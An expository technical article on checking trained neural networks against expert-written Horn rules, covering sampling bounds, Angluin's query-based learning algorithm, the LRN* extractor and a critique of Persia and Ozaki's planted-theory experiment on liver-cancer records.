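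These results all concern the worst case. A network trained on medical records was not built to encode a 3SAT problem, and Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks even though the general problem is just as hard. Unless P equals NP, no method is fast on every network, so no one can be sure in advance that a particular check will finish in reasonable time.

### How much a specification leaves open

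Before checking a network, an expert may want to know whether any network could obey all the rules. Wurm calls such rules consistent and proves that deciding consistency is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. The proof again uses a list of clauses. One rule requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and others require it to be 1 wherever the clauses are all true. A network can obey all these rules only if the clauses are never all true.

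This is not a serious problem for Horn rules. If the network only accepts or rejects, any set of Horn rules is consistent, because a network that rejects everything obeys them all. If the network predicts a variable, two rules can conflict. For example, a network that predicts *measles* cannot satisfy both fever ∧ rash → measles and vaccinated ∧ measles → ⊥ for a vaccinated patient with a fever and a rash. These conflicts are easy to find. The expert pairs each rule that requires a positive answer with each rule that forbids one, combines the input conditions of the two rules, and chains forward with the background rules about the inputs. If this does not reach ⊥, some permitted input meets both conditions, and any answer to it breaks one of the two rules. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of rules.

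Wurm also studies whether a rule set is exhaustive, meaning that it allows at most one output for each input. For a network with one real input x, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive, since only the constant function 0 obeys them. Without the second rule, the output could also increase with x when x > 0.

Wurm proves that if a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of rules holds for a ReLU network with real inputs, the network computes a constant function. The theorem covers rules built from intervals, linear inequalities and counts of conditions.

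The proof changes a network slightly without breaking any rule. If a network is not constant, its output has the same non-zero slope throughout some small box of inputs. The box can be small enough that each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere in it. The proof then shifts inputs within the box before they enter the network, keeping the boundary fixed. The output at the centre becomes the original output at a neighbouring point. That output already satisfied every rule that applies in the box, so the altered network computes a different function but still satisfies all the rules.

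With Boolean inputs, a finite list of rules can determine a predictor completely, for instance with one rule per interpretation. But Horn rules cannot determine a network that only accepts or rejects unless they forbid every interpretation, because they never require it to accept one. If M interpretations satisfy the background rules, the network may accept any subset of them, which leaves 2^M possible functions. Five of the eight interpretations satisfy the two penguin rules, so 32 of the 256 Boolean functions of three variables comply with both, from the one that accepts nothing to the one that accepts all five. Passing the check therefore rules out certain errors but gives little information about the network's other behavior.

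### Sampling instead of proof

A checker who can tolerate some uncertainty can avoid the worst case by running the network on random inputs. Suppose that violations make up at least a fraction ε of the distribution from which the inputs come. Each independent draw then misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, and N draws all miss them with probability at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

If a network violates the rules on at least a fraction ε of the input distribution, the probability that N independent random inputs reveal no violation is at most δ when N ≥ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 300. So if 300 random inputs produce no violation, we can have 95% confidence that violations make up under 1% of the distribution. Here, 95% confidence means that a network with a violation rate of 1% or more would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

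The number of draws needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of variables. Higher confidence takes few extra draws, with 99% requiring about 460, but the number rises in proportion to the rarity of the violations. The checker needs about 30,000 draws to show that the violation rate is under 0.01%.

With 20 rules, a checker may want to clear each rule that shows no violation, even if other rules fail. By the union bound, the probability of clearing at least one bad rule by luck is at most the sum of the 20 separate probabilities, so holding each to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 keeps the total within 0.05. The formula then gives about 600 draws, and the same 600 inputs can test all the rules. If the checker passes the network only when all 20 rules show no violation, 300 draws are enough, because any one bad rule would show a violation with 95% probability.

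These small numbers depend on choosing the rules before drawing the sample. A learning program chooses its rules after seeing the network's answers, so the sample has to guard against every set of rules the program might have produced. Persia and Ozaki give the standard bound for this case:

N ≥ (1/ε)·log₂(|H|/δ).

H is the class of possible hypotheses, and |H| is the number of logically distinct ones. For Horn rules over n variables, |H| is roughly 2 to the power of C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Its logarithm still grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, and so does N.

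| What the sample should establish, with 95% confidence | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Violations of one given rule are under 1% | 300 |
| Violations of one given rule are under 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Violations are under 1% for each of 20 given rules that shows none | 600 |
| A learned set of Horn rules over 20 variables disagrees with the network on under 1% | 18 million |
| The same over 204 variables | about 10⁶² |

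Twenty variables have only about a million interpretations, so running the network on all of them would take less computation than drawing the sample. Persia and Ozaki call the sample infeasible for their 204 variables and use a much smaller one. A checker who revises a background rule after seeing the results is in a similar position to the learning program, and should test the revised rule on new inputs.

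### Tests that never reach the rule

The 300 draws bound the share of violations among all inputs, which can be a very weak guarantee. Suppose a rule's antecedent has 40 variables, about as many as in the rules that Persia and Ozaki extracted from their medical network. If each variable is true with probability 1/2, a random interpretation makes all 40 true and the consequent false with probability 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in 2.2 trillion. At a million runs per second, finding a single input that tests the rule would take 25 days on average.

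When a rule has 40 variables in its antecedent, only a fraction 2⁻⁴¹ of interpretations break it, so a sample of 300 will almost certainly contain none of them, and any network will pass. The resulting claim, that violations make up under 1% of all interpretations, is uninformative because it is true of every possible network, even one that accepts everything. This is already the case with six variables in the antecedent, where the fraction that breaks the rule is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

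The remedy is to sample only interpretations that break the rule. The checker fixes the antecedent variables as true and the consequent as false, and randomises the rest. The network should reject every interpretation in the sample, so any acceptance is a violation. If it rejects all 300, the checker can have 95% confidence that it accepts under 1% of the interpretations that break the rule. Unrestricted uniform sampling would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ draws to give an equally strong guarantee. Each rule needs its own sample, so checking 20 rules separately takes 20 × 600 = 12,000 runs, which is still a small number.

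The guarantee covers only the distribution that the checker uses for the remaining variables, and uniform random values can be a poor choice. The medical data had 26 numerical features, each split into three intervals. If the checker sets all the interval variables independently and uniformly at random, the chance that every feature has exactly one true interval is (3/8)²⁶, or about 8 in a trillion. The network might reject nearly all of these records because their intervals clash, and the test would then provide little information about realistic patients. It is better to draw one interval per feature, or to take real records and overwrite only the variables that the rule mentions.

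Random sampling can still miss rare violations. If a rule fixes 41 of the 102 medical variables, the other 61 allow about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ interpretations. One percent of that is 2.3 × 10¹⁶, so a network can pass the test with a huge number of violations left. If there is only one violation, 300 uniform draws find it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. More sampling does not solve this in general, as the 3SAT network shows. If exactly one interpretation satisfies the clauses, the network accepts only that one, and random tests can hardly distinguish it from a network that accepts nothing.

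A checker who can read the network's weights can sample those instead of testing random inputs. Czumaj and Sohler describe networks that accept so few inputs that finding one by random sampling would take exponentially many draws on average. Their method detects these networks by examining the sub-network formed by a small random set of input and hidden neurons. For a fixed accuracy, the number of weights it reads does not depend on the size of the network.

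However, the method only has to reject networks that are far from accepting nothing, meaning that no change to a small share of the weights would remove almost all of the accepted inputs. A network that accepts a single interpretation is never far, so the method may pass it. The method also treats all interpretations as equally likely. Czumaj and Sohler prove that if the inputs come from an unknown distribution instead, the number of queries has to grow almost in proportion to the number of input variables.

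## Testing a network by asking it questions

Unlike random sampling, a program can use the network's answers so far to choose its next input. Computer scientists study such programs in the exact learning model, developed by Dana Angluin in the 1980s, in which a learner identifies a hidden target by asking a teacher questions. Here the learner is a program that builds a set of Horn rules, the teacher is the trained network, and the target is the network's formula. The learner doesn't need access to the training data. In *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, Ozaki (2024) points out that this data is often unavailable for proprietary models.

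### Membership and equivalence queries

A *membership query* asks whether the network accepts a given interpretation, and running the network once answers it. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed set of rules, the hypothesis, matches the network on every interpretation. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, an interpretation on which the hypothesis and the network disagree.

Ozaki compares the learner to a doctor trying to identify a patient's infection. The patient can say whether they had a fever, which is like answering a membership query. But the patient can't confirm or refute a proposed diagnosis, which would be like answering an equivalence query. A network has the same limitation, since no single run shows whether a set of rules describes it on every input. The learner instead runs the network on a batch of random interpretations and looks for a disagreement with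 the hypothesis. If it finds none, it treats the answer to the equivalence query as yes, although the hypothesis is only probably close to correct.

The learner needs both membership and equivalence queries. A set of Horn rules can accept exactly one interpretation, using one short rule per variable to set that variable true or false. There are 2ⁿ such targets over n variables, and each membership query answered "no" eliminates only one of them. *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) cites proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all sets of Horn rules from either type of query alone.

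### The classic algorithm

With both types of query, Angluin and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns any set of Horn rules in polynomial time. It keeps a hypothesis H and a list S of interpretations that the target rejects. Both start empty, and the learner then repeats these steps:

1. Ask an equivalence query about H. If the answer is yes, output H and stop.
2. If the counterexample x breaks a rule in H, the target must accept x. Delete every rule that x breaks and go back to step 1.
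3. Otherwise, the target rejects x. Intersect x with each interpretation s in S. Whenever the intersection is smaller than s, ask a membership query about it.
4. If the target rejects any of these intersections, take the first s in the list for which this happened and replace it with its intersection. If not, add x to the end of S.
5. Rebuild H from S. For each s, include every rule whose antecedent is the whole of s and whose consequent is ⊥ or a variable outside s. Go back to step 1.

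In step 5, the learner guesses rules. If the target rejects s, then s breaks some rule of the target, but the learner cannot tell which one from the answer "no". The broken rule's antecedent must lie inside s and its consequent outside, so the learner proposes every consequent that fits. Some of these guesses are wrong, and the learner uses accepted counterexamples to remove them in step 2.

A correct guess can still have too many conditions. Suppose the target is the single rule a → ⊥ and there are 20 other variables. A rejected interpretation that contains *a* and ten of the others produces a correct rule with eleven conditions, but that rule doesn't exclude most of the interpretations the target rejects. The teacher could then return an interpretation with a different ten, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. The learner therefore has to remove irrelevant variables from its rejected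 interpretations.

Angluin and colleagues show that a learner can loop forever if it shrinks a counterexample by switching variables off one at a time and keeping each change if the target still rejects the result. For example, suppose the target consists of penguin → bird and penguin ∧ hungry → dives, and the first counterexample is {bird, penguin, hungry}, which breaks only the rule about diving. The learner switches off *bird*, and the target still rejects the result, which now breaks both rules. The learner can then switch off *hungry* too, leaving {penguin}, which breaks only penguin → bird. It learns that rule but nothing about diving, so the teacher can return {bird, penguin, hungry} again, and the learner repeats the same steps.

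Intersection avoids this problem. If x breaks a rule and s contains the rule's whole antecedent, x ∩ s breaks the same rule, because the antecedent is in both sets and the consequent is missing from x, so it is also missing from the intersection. Replacing only the first suitable s in step 4 keeps the list S short. Angluin and colleagues prove that no two interpretations in S ever break the same rule of the target, so S never has more entries than the target has rules.

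In the example run, the target consists of the rules a ∧ b → c and a ∧ c → d. The table shows the rejected counterexamples, and its last column lists the rules that remain after accepted counterexamples removed the wrong guesses.

| Counterexample | Step 4 | S | Remaining rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | S is empty, so the learner adds it | {a, b, c} | a ∧ b ∧ c → d |
| {a, b, d} | The target rejects the intersection {a, b}, which replaces {a, b, c} | {a, b} | a ∧ b → c, a ∧ b → d |
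| {a, c} | The target accepts the intersection {a}, so the learner adds {a, c} | {a, b}, {a, c} | a ∧ b → c, a ∧ b → d, a ∧ c → d |

The final hypothesis is equivalent to the target but has one redundant rule, a ∧ b → d, which follows from the other two.

A faster version of the algorithm records the consequents it has ruled out, so it does not propose them again after shrinking an antecedent. For a target with m rules over n variables, it makes at most m²(n + 1) membership queries and receives at most m(2n + 1) counterexamples. With 20 rules and 204 variables, these limits are 82,000 membership queries and about 8,200 equivalence queries. If the teacher is a network, each equivalence query requires a batch of runs.

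These guarantees hold only if some set of Horn rules can express the target. Blum and colleagues point out that the classic algorithm may never stop if the network's formula is not Horn.

### Starting from the background rules

The learner can serve as a checker if its first hypothesis is the set of background rules. The first equivalence query then tests whether the network agrees with those rules. A counterexample that the network accepts is a violation of the rules. If the network instead rejects the counterexample, it is stricter than the rules, and the learner can look for the additional rule it follows.

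The penguin network from the first section illustrates both cases. It accepts {}, {bird}, {bird, flies}, {penguin, bird} and {penguin, bird, flies}. The background rules are penguin → bird and penguin ∧ flies → ⊥. One possible run goes as follows.

| Hypothesis | Counterexample | Network | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguin → bird, penguin ∧ flies → ⊥ | {penguin, bird, flies} | accepts | Reports a violation of penguin ∧ flies → ⊥ and deletes the rule |
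| penguin → bird | {flies} | rejects | Adds flies → penguin, flies → bird and flies → ⊥ |
| penguin → bird, flies → penguin, flies → bird, flies → ⊥ | {bird, flies} | accepts | Deletes flies → penguin and flies → ⊥ |
| penguin → bird, flies → bird | none | | Stops |

The learner has found the broken rule and discovered flies → bird, which nobody had written down. The teacher could have returned {flies} first, but the learner would still have found the violation before the run ended. As long as the hypothesis contains a rule that the network breaks, the two are not equivalent, so the teacher cannot correctly answer yes to an equivalence query.

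The network also accepted the third counterexample, {bird, flies}, but this broke only two of the learner's guesses, so it is not a violation. A checker therefore has to record which rules came from the experts and which the learner proposed.

The classic algorithm must also store the surviving background rules separately and add them back each time it rebuilds the hypothesis, so that the learner never has to rediscover them. Step 5 rebuilds the hypothesis from S alone, which would otherwise discard these rules the first time the network rejected a counterexample. Every interpretation in S satisfies the surviving background rules, and so do all the intersections, because the models of Horn rules are closed under intersection. Each entry in S therefore breaks a rule of the target that the surviving background rules do not entail.

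The learner's membership queries only test interpretations that satisfy the surviving background rules, so they can never reveal a violation of those rules. Only equivalence queries can reveal violations, and a random batch can easily miss them. Suppose the network rejects half of all interpretations even though the rules allow them, while one interpretation in a million is a violation. At the start, the batches will then contain about 500,000 interpretations that show the network is too strict for each one that shows a violation. The learner has to find rules that account for these extra rejections before violations make up a sizeable share of the counterexamples.

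If the only goal is to check whether the network breaks the given rules, it is better to sample interpretations that break them, as described in the previous section. The learner is more useful for finding rules that nobody thought to write down. The two methods are easy to combine, since a batch can include some interpretations that break each background rule. Any of these that the network accepts is a valid counterexample.

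### Asking about rules instead of cases

The classic algorithm adds every rule that could explain a rejection and removes the wrong ones only when counterexamples arrive. *Learning from Entailment* (Frazier and Pitt, 1993) studies a teacher that answers questions about rules directly. In a membership query, the learner now asks whether the target entails a given rule, such as penguin → bird. A counterexample to an equivalence query is a rule that either the target or the hypothesis entails, but not both.

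According to *New Steps on the Exact Learning of CNF* (2016), Frazier and Pitt describe their learner, LRN, as the classic algorithm "with some twists". The paper also shows how to run the classic algorithm with a teacher who can only say whether the target entails a given rule. To find out whether an interpretation satisfies the target, the learner takes all the variables that are true in the interpretation as an antecedent and asks about a rule for each possible consequent that is false in it. The interpretation breaks all of these rules, so it satisfies the target only if the target entails none of them.

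The learner must also translate each counterexample from a rule into a set of true variables. Suppose the hypothesis entails penguin → flies but the target does not. The learner starts with {penguin} and repeatedly adds variables that the target forces to be true, such as *bird*. This is forward chaining, with membership queries in place of a written list of rules. The result, {penguin, bird}, satisfies the target but violates the hypothesis because *flies* is missing. If the target entails a rule and the hypothesis does not, the learner chains forward with the hypothesis instead, which takes no queries.

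Persia and Ozaki adapt LRN to networks and call the result LRN*. Like the classic algorithm, it replaces the first interpretation in S that it can shrink, or adds the new one to the end if it can't shrink any. It builds the hypothesis differently, by asking the network, for each s in S, whether it entails the rule from s to each variable outside s and to ⊥. LRN* adds a rule to the hypothesis only if the answer is "yes". If s contains 40 of 204 variables, this takes 165 questions.

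If all the answers are correct, the hypothesis never contains a rule that the network breaks. But a network classifies interpretations, so it can't be asked directly whether it entails penguin → bird. LRN* therefore uses partial interpretations.

### What an unknown value can settle

A network that handled unknown values consistently would accept a partial interpretation exactly when it accepts at least one completion of it. The checker could then test a whole rule in one run by setting the antecedent variables to true, the consequent to false, and everything else to unknown. If the consequent is ⊥, only the antecedent variables need a value. Every completion of this input breaks the rule, so the network would violate the rule if it accepted the input and respect it otherwise.

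To check penguin → bird, for example, the input has *penguin* true, *bird* false and *flies* unknown. Its two completions are {penguin} and {penguin, flies}. The penguin network rejects both, so a consistent version would reject the partial input. For penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, the input has *penguin* and *flies* true and *bird* unknown. A consistent version would accept this input because the network accepts one of its completions, {penguin, bird, flies}.

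With such a network, a checker could test 20 background rules in 20 runs and would not need a learner. But the previous section described checking a rule as co-NP-complete, and one run of a network takes only polynomial time. The hard part is therefore training, which would have to produce a network that gives the right answer for every combination of known and unknown values. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Persia and Ozaki trained their network on partial interpretations with labels computed from known rules, but a network can fit its training examples and still be wrong about others.

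An inconsistent network can raise a false alarm by accepting the partial input but rejecting every completion. The checker can investigate by filling in the unknown values one at a time. It sets the next unknown variable to true and runs the network again. If the network rejects the result, the checker tries false instead. If the network accepts at every stage, the search ends with a full interpretation that the network accepts and the rule forbids, which is a real violation however the network treats unknown values. If the network rejects both values at some stage, the search has exposed an inconsistency, though a violation may still exist elsewhere. With 100 unknown variables, the search takes at most 200 runs.

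The network may also reject the partial input but accept one of its completions. The rule then appears to hold although the network breaks it, and the checker cannot run a similar search because it has no accepted input to start from. An accepted partial input is therefore worth investigating, but a rejected one does not show that the rule holds unless there is separate evidence that the network handles unknown values correctly. Without it, the checker still has to sample full interpretations or use a solver.

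Unknown values can also make counterexamples more informative. If the network rejects the full interpretation {penguin}, the reason could be penguin → bird, penguin → flies or penguin → ⊥. If it consistently rejects the partial interpretation with *penguin* true, *bird* false and *flies* unknown, it must respect penguin → bird. The difference grows with the number of variables. A rejected full interpretation with 40 of 102 variables true has 63 possible consequents, counting ⊥. If the same 40 are true but only one variable is false and the rest are unknown, the only possible consequents are the false variable and ⊥.

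### The missing step in LRN*

The published pseudo-code for LRN* treats every counterexample as an interpretation that the network rejects, and has no step for one that the network accepts. This is reasonable when the hypothesis starts empty and the network's answers about rules are correct, because the learner then adds only rules that the network respects. It fails when the hypothesis starts with background rules, because the network may accept an interpretation that breaks one of them, which the check is meant to detect. Persia and Ozaki's program may handle this case.

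Suppose someone follows the pseudo-code on the penguin example but starts with the two background rules. The first counterexample is {penguin, bird, flies}, which the network accepts, but LRN* adds it to S as if the network had rejected it. Since all three variables are true, the only possible consequent is ⊥, and the network does not entail penguin ∧ bird ∧ flies → ⊥. So when LRN* rebuilds its hypothesis from S, it gets no rules and loses both background rules, including the one the network satisfies. LRN* can still learn penguin → bird and flies → bird, so its final output correctly describes the network, but it never reports that the network violates a background rule.

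Keeping the background rules at each rebuild would not be enough to fix this. The hypothesis would still contain penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, so the next equivalence query could return {penguin, bird, flies} again. LRN* would then add another copy to S and keep repeating this until it reached a query limit.

The same problem can arise when LRN* starts with no rules if the network handles unknown values inconsistently. LRN* may add a rule because the network wrongly rejected the partial input used to test it. When an accepted counterexample later breaks the rule, LRN* cannot delete it. If LRN* queries the network about the rule again, it gets the same wrong answer.

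The classic algorithm deletes any rule that an accepted counterexample breaks. Blum and colleagues' learner stores all the accepted counterexamples and proposes only Horn rules that every one of them satisfies. Either approach would repair LRN* as a learner, but a checker has to do more, because deleting a background rule is a decision about the specification.

### Reporting a violation or revising the rules

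When the network breaks a background rule, the simplest response is to report the interpretation and stop. This shows that the network fails the check, but it gives only one example and leaves the other rules untested. The checker can instead record the violation, remove the broken rule from the hypothesis and continue. The final hypothesis describes the network, while the experts' original list is unchanged, so comparing the two shows which background rules the network breaks and which additional rules it satisfies.

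Deleting a rule that the network violates can also remove a weaker rule that it satisfies. Suppose the network accepts flying penguins only if they are marked as chicks. It violates penguin ∧ flies → ⊥ but satisfies the weaker rule penguin ∧ flies → chick. Once the learner has deleted the stronger rule, it has to learn the weaker one from rejected counterexamples.

The worst choice is to overwrite the specification with the revised rules and test the network again. The network would pass, but only because the checker had removed every rule that it broke. The teacher is always right in the exact learning model, but in a check the background rules are supposed to be right and the network is tested against them.

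*Theory revision* is the task of correcting a set of rules that is nearly right, with a teacher who knows the correct version. Doshi (2003), in *Revising Horn Formulas*, gives the example of predicting when a roommate will cook. The first attempt is the rule

hungry ∧ no-fight ∧ his-turn ∧ no-leftovers → cooks.

One evening all four conditions hold, but the roommate does not cook because a friend has invited him over. The rule needs only one more condition, *not-invited*, so starting again from nothing would be wasteful.

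Doshi measures how wrong the initial rules are by their *revision distance*, the smallest number of literals that must be added or deleted to reach the target. The number of queries a revision algorithm makes is allowed to grow polynomially with this distance but only logarithmically with the total number of variables. The logarithm can come from a binary search. Suppose a rule is missing one condition, and the teacher accepts an interpretation that breaks the rule as written. The learner switches on half of the variables that might be the missing condition, leaving the consequent false. If the teacher rejects the new interpretation, the missing condition is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other half. Repeating this finds the condition among 204 variables in about eight membership queries.

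If a network is close to its specification, revision could therefore describe the differences with far fewer queries than learning all its rules from scratch. The number of queries would depend mainly on how much the network and the experts disagree. *Learning and Verifying Quantified Boolean Queries by Example* (2013) proposes the same goal for database queries: a program would ask a few membership questions to correct a query that is close to what the user meant.

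However, Doshi's algorithm covers only a narrow class of rules. Each rule's consequent must appear in no other rule and cannot be ⊥. This excludes prohibitions such as penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, and therefore all but one of the 215 Horn rules in the road requirements. It also excludes the pair penguin → bird and flies → bird, which share a consequent, so the algorithm could not handle the penguin example.

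### Background rules that shorten an explanation

Background rules can also make extracted rules easier to read. Labaf, Hitzler and Evans (2017), in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*, give an example in which a network follows two rules:

apple ∧ ripe → harvest

banana ∧ ripe → harvest

If the background contains apple → fruit and banana → fruit, the single rule fruit ∧ ripe → harvest can replace the two rules apple ∧ ripe → harvest and banana ∧ ripe → harvest. The network has no input for *fruit*; the term comes from the background.

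When the background rules are added, the shorter rules must entail the same outputs as the original rules for every input. Labaf and colleagues assume that the network is monotone, meaning that making more inputs true never turns an output off. They also require that the background rules contain none of the network's outputs and contain its inputs only in antecedents.

This last condition excludes penguin → bird if both variables are inputs. To see why it is needed, suppose a network outputs *swims* whenever *penguin* is true and *feathered* whenever *bird* is true. Given {penguin} alone, it outputs only *swims*. With penguin → bird in the background, any rules that derive *feathered* from *bird* will also derive it from *penguin*, so they cannot reproduce the network's behavior. The input {penguin} breaks the background rule, and someone checking the network would want to examine such inputs.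 Labaf and colleagues' method rules out these conflicts in advance, so it cannot detect them.

Even when these requirements are met, the shortened rules may not be unique. Suppose a network has one rule with n conditions, and the background knowledge contains two more general terms for each condition. Choosing one term for each condition gives 2ⁿ versions, or more than a million for 20 conditions. All of them describe the network equally well, but an expert may find some much easier to understand. Finding all the versions takes exponential time in the worst case. Labaf and colleagues regard their results as a foundation for further work rather than as directly applicable in practice.

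## A controlled test with known medical rules

In 2022, Persia and Ozaki tested LRN*, their program for learning Horn rules from a network, on a problem whose answer they already knew. They built a set of Horn rules from medical records, used it to label training examples, trained a network on them, and ran LRN* on the network. A set of rules used this way is a planted theory.

Nobody knows which rules an ordinary network has learned, so if the extracted rules look wrong, the fault could lie with the network or with the extraction. A planted theory lets the experimenters find out which, because they can compare both the network and the extracted rules with it.

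### From patient records to planted rules

The records describe 165 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, at a university hospital in Portugal. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *HCC Survival* (2017) page lists 49 features for each patient, including age, smoking, diabetes and blood test results. It also records that 102 patients were alive a year after diagnosis and 63 were not. About 10% of the values are missing, and only eight patients have complete records.

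Persia and Ozaki split 26 of the features into three intervals each. Three of these 26 are graded clinical scores, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository counts as qualitative. The 23 features they did not split already had yes-or-no values. With one more variable for survival, the total was 26 × 3 + 23 + 1 = 102. Adding the negation of each variable brought it to 204.

Each patient's record then became a rule, with the known features as the antecedent and the outcome as the consequent:

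medium-hemoglobin ∧ … ∧ not-obese → survives

This means anyone who matches the patient on every recorded feature also survives. For a patient who died, the consequent is the twin *not-survives*. The planted theory consists of these rules (at most 165) and 102 rules that prevent a variable and its twin from both being true.

No doctor would write such rules, because each has about 40 conditions and describes a single patient. If one feature changes, the rule no longer applies. The experiment therefore tests whether LRN* can recover rules from a network, and for that purpose the rules don't need to be true of liver cancer in general.

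### Training the network

The training examples were synthetic. Persia and Ozaki generated random partial interpretations and labelled each one 1 if it satisfied the planted theory and 0 if it broke a rule. Most random inputs satisfied the theory, so Persia and Ozaki created extra negative examples by breaking the patients' rules. The final set had 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The labels contain no errors, and a set of Horn rules fits them perfectly, which makes this an easier case than a network trained on real outcomes.

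Persia and Ozaki tried 4,080 combinations of network shape and learning rate and trained each one three times on different splits of the data. The best network had five hidden layers of 32, 16, 8, 16 and 32 neurons, with about 8,000 weights in total, and reached an accuracy of 96.1%. Its true accuracy may be slightly lower, since the best of 4,080 scores on a few hundred examples is partly luck.

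### Results

Persia and Ozaki ran LRN* with a limit of 100 equivalence queries, which took about 60 hours. The extracted rules included 20 long rules from the planted theory, or about an eighth of the patients' rules. LRN* also found other rules that the theory entails. The paper does not give the total number of extracted rules or how many were wrong.

For comparison, they trained a decision tree on the network's answers, which took about 120 hours. They then ran the planted theory, the network, the extracted rules and the tree on the same partial interpretations and counted how often their answers differed.

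| Compared | Inputs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Planted theory and extracted rules | 9.2% |
| Planted theory and network | 6.0% |
| Extracted rules and network | 5.8% |
| Planted theory and decision tree | 8.4% |

The tree took twice as long as LRN* but came slightly closer to the planted theory. Persia and Ozaki also noticed that the network became more accurate when its training examples had more unknown values, and that this improved the extracted rules, but they give no figures.

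### Combining the percentages

The first three percentages together contain more information than they do separately. The theory, the network and the extracted rules each answer yes or no, so whenever they don't all agree, exactly one of them differs from the other two. Let *t*, *n* and *e* be the shares of inputs on which the theory, the network and the extracted rules, respectively, are the odd one out. Then

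t + e = 9.2,  t + n = 6.0,  n + e = 5.8,

which gives t = 4.7, n = 1.3 and e = 4.5.

The network's answer differs from the planted theory's on 6.0% of inputs. The extracted rules give the same wrong answer on 4.7% of inputs, so they reproduce nearly four-fifths of the network's errors. On another 4.5% of inputs, the network is right and the extracted rules are wrong.

This is encouraging for using extracted rules to check a network. A checker who compared the extracted rules with the planted theory would flag 9.2% of inputs, and about half of those would be real errors by the network. Running the network once on each flagged input would identify the errors.

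Even a useless set of rules can reproduce a network's errors. If the network erred only by accepting forbidden inputs, an empty set of rules would reproduce every error, because it accepts everything. Judging the result therefore requires knowing which kind of error the network made and how many inputs the theory forbids, but the paper reports neither.

### Why there is no violation rate

The 6.0% counts violations together with inputs on which the network is only stricter than the planted theory. Suppose the theory forbids 100 of 1,000 inputs. The two imaginary networks below disagree with it equally often:

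| | Forbidden inputs accepted | Allowed inputs rejected | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 6.0% |
| Network B | 0 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 6.0% |

Network A commits a violation on most of the forbidden inputs, while network B never does. Persia and Ozaki's network could resemble either one.

The percentages also need a baseline. An empty set of rules disagrees with the planted theory on exactly the inputs the theory forbids. If those inputs make up half of the comparison set, 9.2% is a good result, but if they make up only 5%, the empty set would disagree less with the theory than the network, the extracted rules and the tree do.

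The paper does not give this share, and we can't work it out from the word "random" alone. If each of the 204 values were independently true, false or unknown with equal probability, some variable and its twin would both be true in all but about six inputs in a million. The planted theory would then reject nearly every input, but Persia and Ozaki found that it accepts most random inputs. If the generator instead kept the twins consistent and chose everything else at random, practically no input would meet all 40 or so conditions of any patient's rule. The theory would then accept the whole comparison set, and the empty set of rules would score a perfect 0%.

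The 20 recovered rules suggest that the inputs for the equivalence queries were neither of these. To learn a patient's rule, LRN* needs a rejected input that contains the rule's whole antecedent, and uniform sampling would almost never produce one. The sampler probably favored inputs close to the patients' records, as in the training set.

### A smaller sample than the theory asks for

The standard bound for learning an arbitrary set of Horn rules over 204 variables calls for an impossibly large sample. Persia and Ozaki replaced it with

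s = ⌈(1/ε)·log₂(2^(|V|^2.1)/δ)⌉,

where |V| is the number of variables, ε the tolerated error rate and δ the tolerated chance of failure. For 204 variables, |V|^2.1 is about 70,800. The paper gives no values for ε and δ, but with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 each equivalence query would take about 7.1 million inputs.

The exponent 2.1 looks arbitrary, and Persia and Ozaki don't derive it from theory, but a counting argument helps defend the smaller sample. LRN* stores at most one new antecedent per equivalence query, so it has at most 100 after 100 queries. Each antecedent takes 204 bits to write down, one per variable, and its possible consequents take another 205, counting ⊥. Every hypothesis LRN* could reach therefore fits in 40,900 bits, so there are at most 2^40,900 of them, and the sample is large enough for a class of 2^70,800 hypotheses.

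However, the guarantee only covers a hypothesis that passes an equivalence query, and the final hypothesis probably didn't pass one. It disagreed with the network on 5.8% of the comparison set. If the queries used similar inputs, even a sample of 70,800 would have contained about 4,100 counterexamples. LRN* most likely stopped because it reached its limit of 100 queries, so more queries might have produced better rules.

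### The companion study and later work

Persia and Ozaki also wrote a companion paper with Johanna Jøsang, *Extracting Horn Theories from Neural Networks with Queries and Counterexamples*, for a 2022 workshop. Media City Bergen's announcement of a talk by Ozaki, *Querying Neural Networks*, seems to describe the same work. It mentions a synthetic dataset and one from ophthalmic optics, which deals with eyes and lenses, but gives no results.

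The classic algorithm may never stop on non-Horn formulas, a case for which Blum and colleagues cite the companion paper. In their own example, the network accepts an interpretation if *a* is false and at least one of *b* and *c* is true. The first counterexample is {d}, which the network rejects, so the learner proposes that *d* implies each of the other variables and ⊥. The network then accepts {b, d}, which leaves only d → b, and {c, d}, which eliminates that rule too. The hypothesis is empty again, and the teacher can return the same three counterexamples indefinitely. A trained network can have a formula like this even if all its labels came from Horn rules, because it does not fit them perfectly. A limit on the number of queries at least guarantees that the run ends.

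Persia (2023) included both papers in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Possibilistic Logic Theories*, which is mainly about learning rules with degrees of confidence. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the liver-cancer test. Blum and colleagues moved on to language models, which have no planted theory to compare with. Ozaki's 2024 overview proposes using queries to verify that a model behaves as expected, but the only Horn experiment it discusses is the one on language models. *Learning logical concepts* (2025), a thesis that Ozaki co-supervised, includes a proof that Horn envelopes are learnable.

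### An experiment on the check itself

Persia and Ozaki had a set of rules, a network and the answers of both on the same inputs, which was almost everything they needed to test their proposed check. They could have calculated a violation rate by dividing the number of forbidden inputs that the network accepted by the total number of forbidden inputs. They could also have started LRN* from the planted theory to see whether it found the violations, after adding the step for accepted counterexamples that the published pseudo-code lacks.

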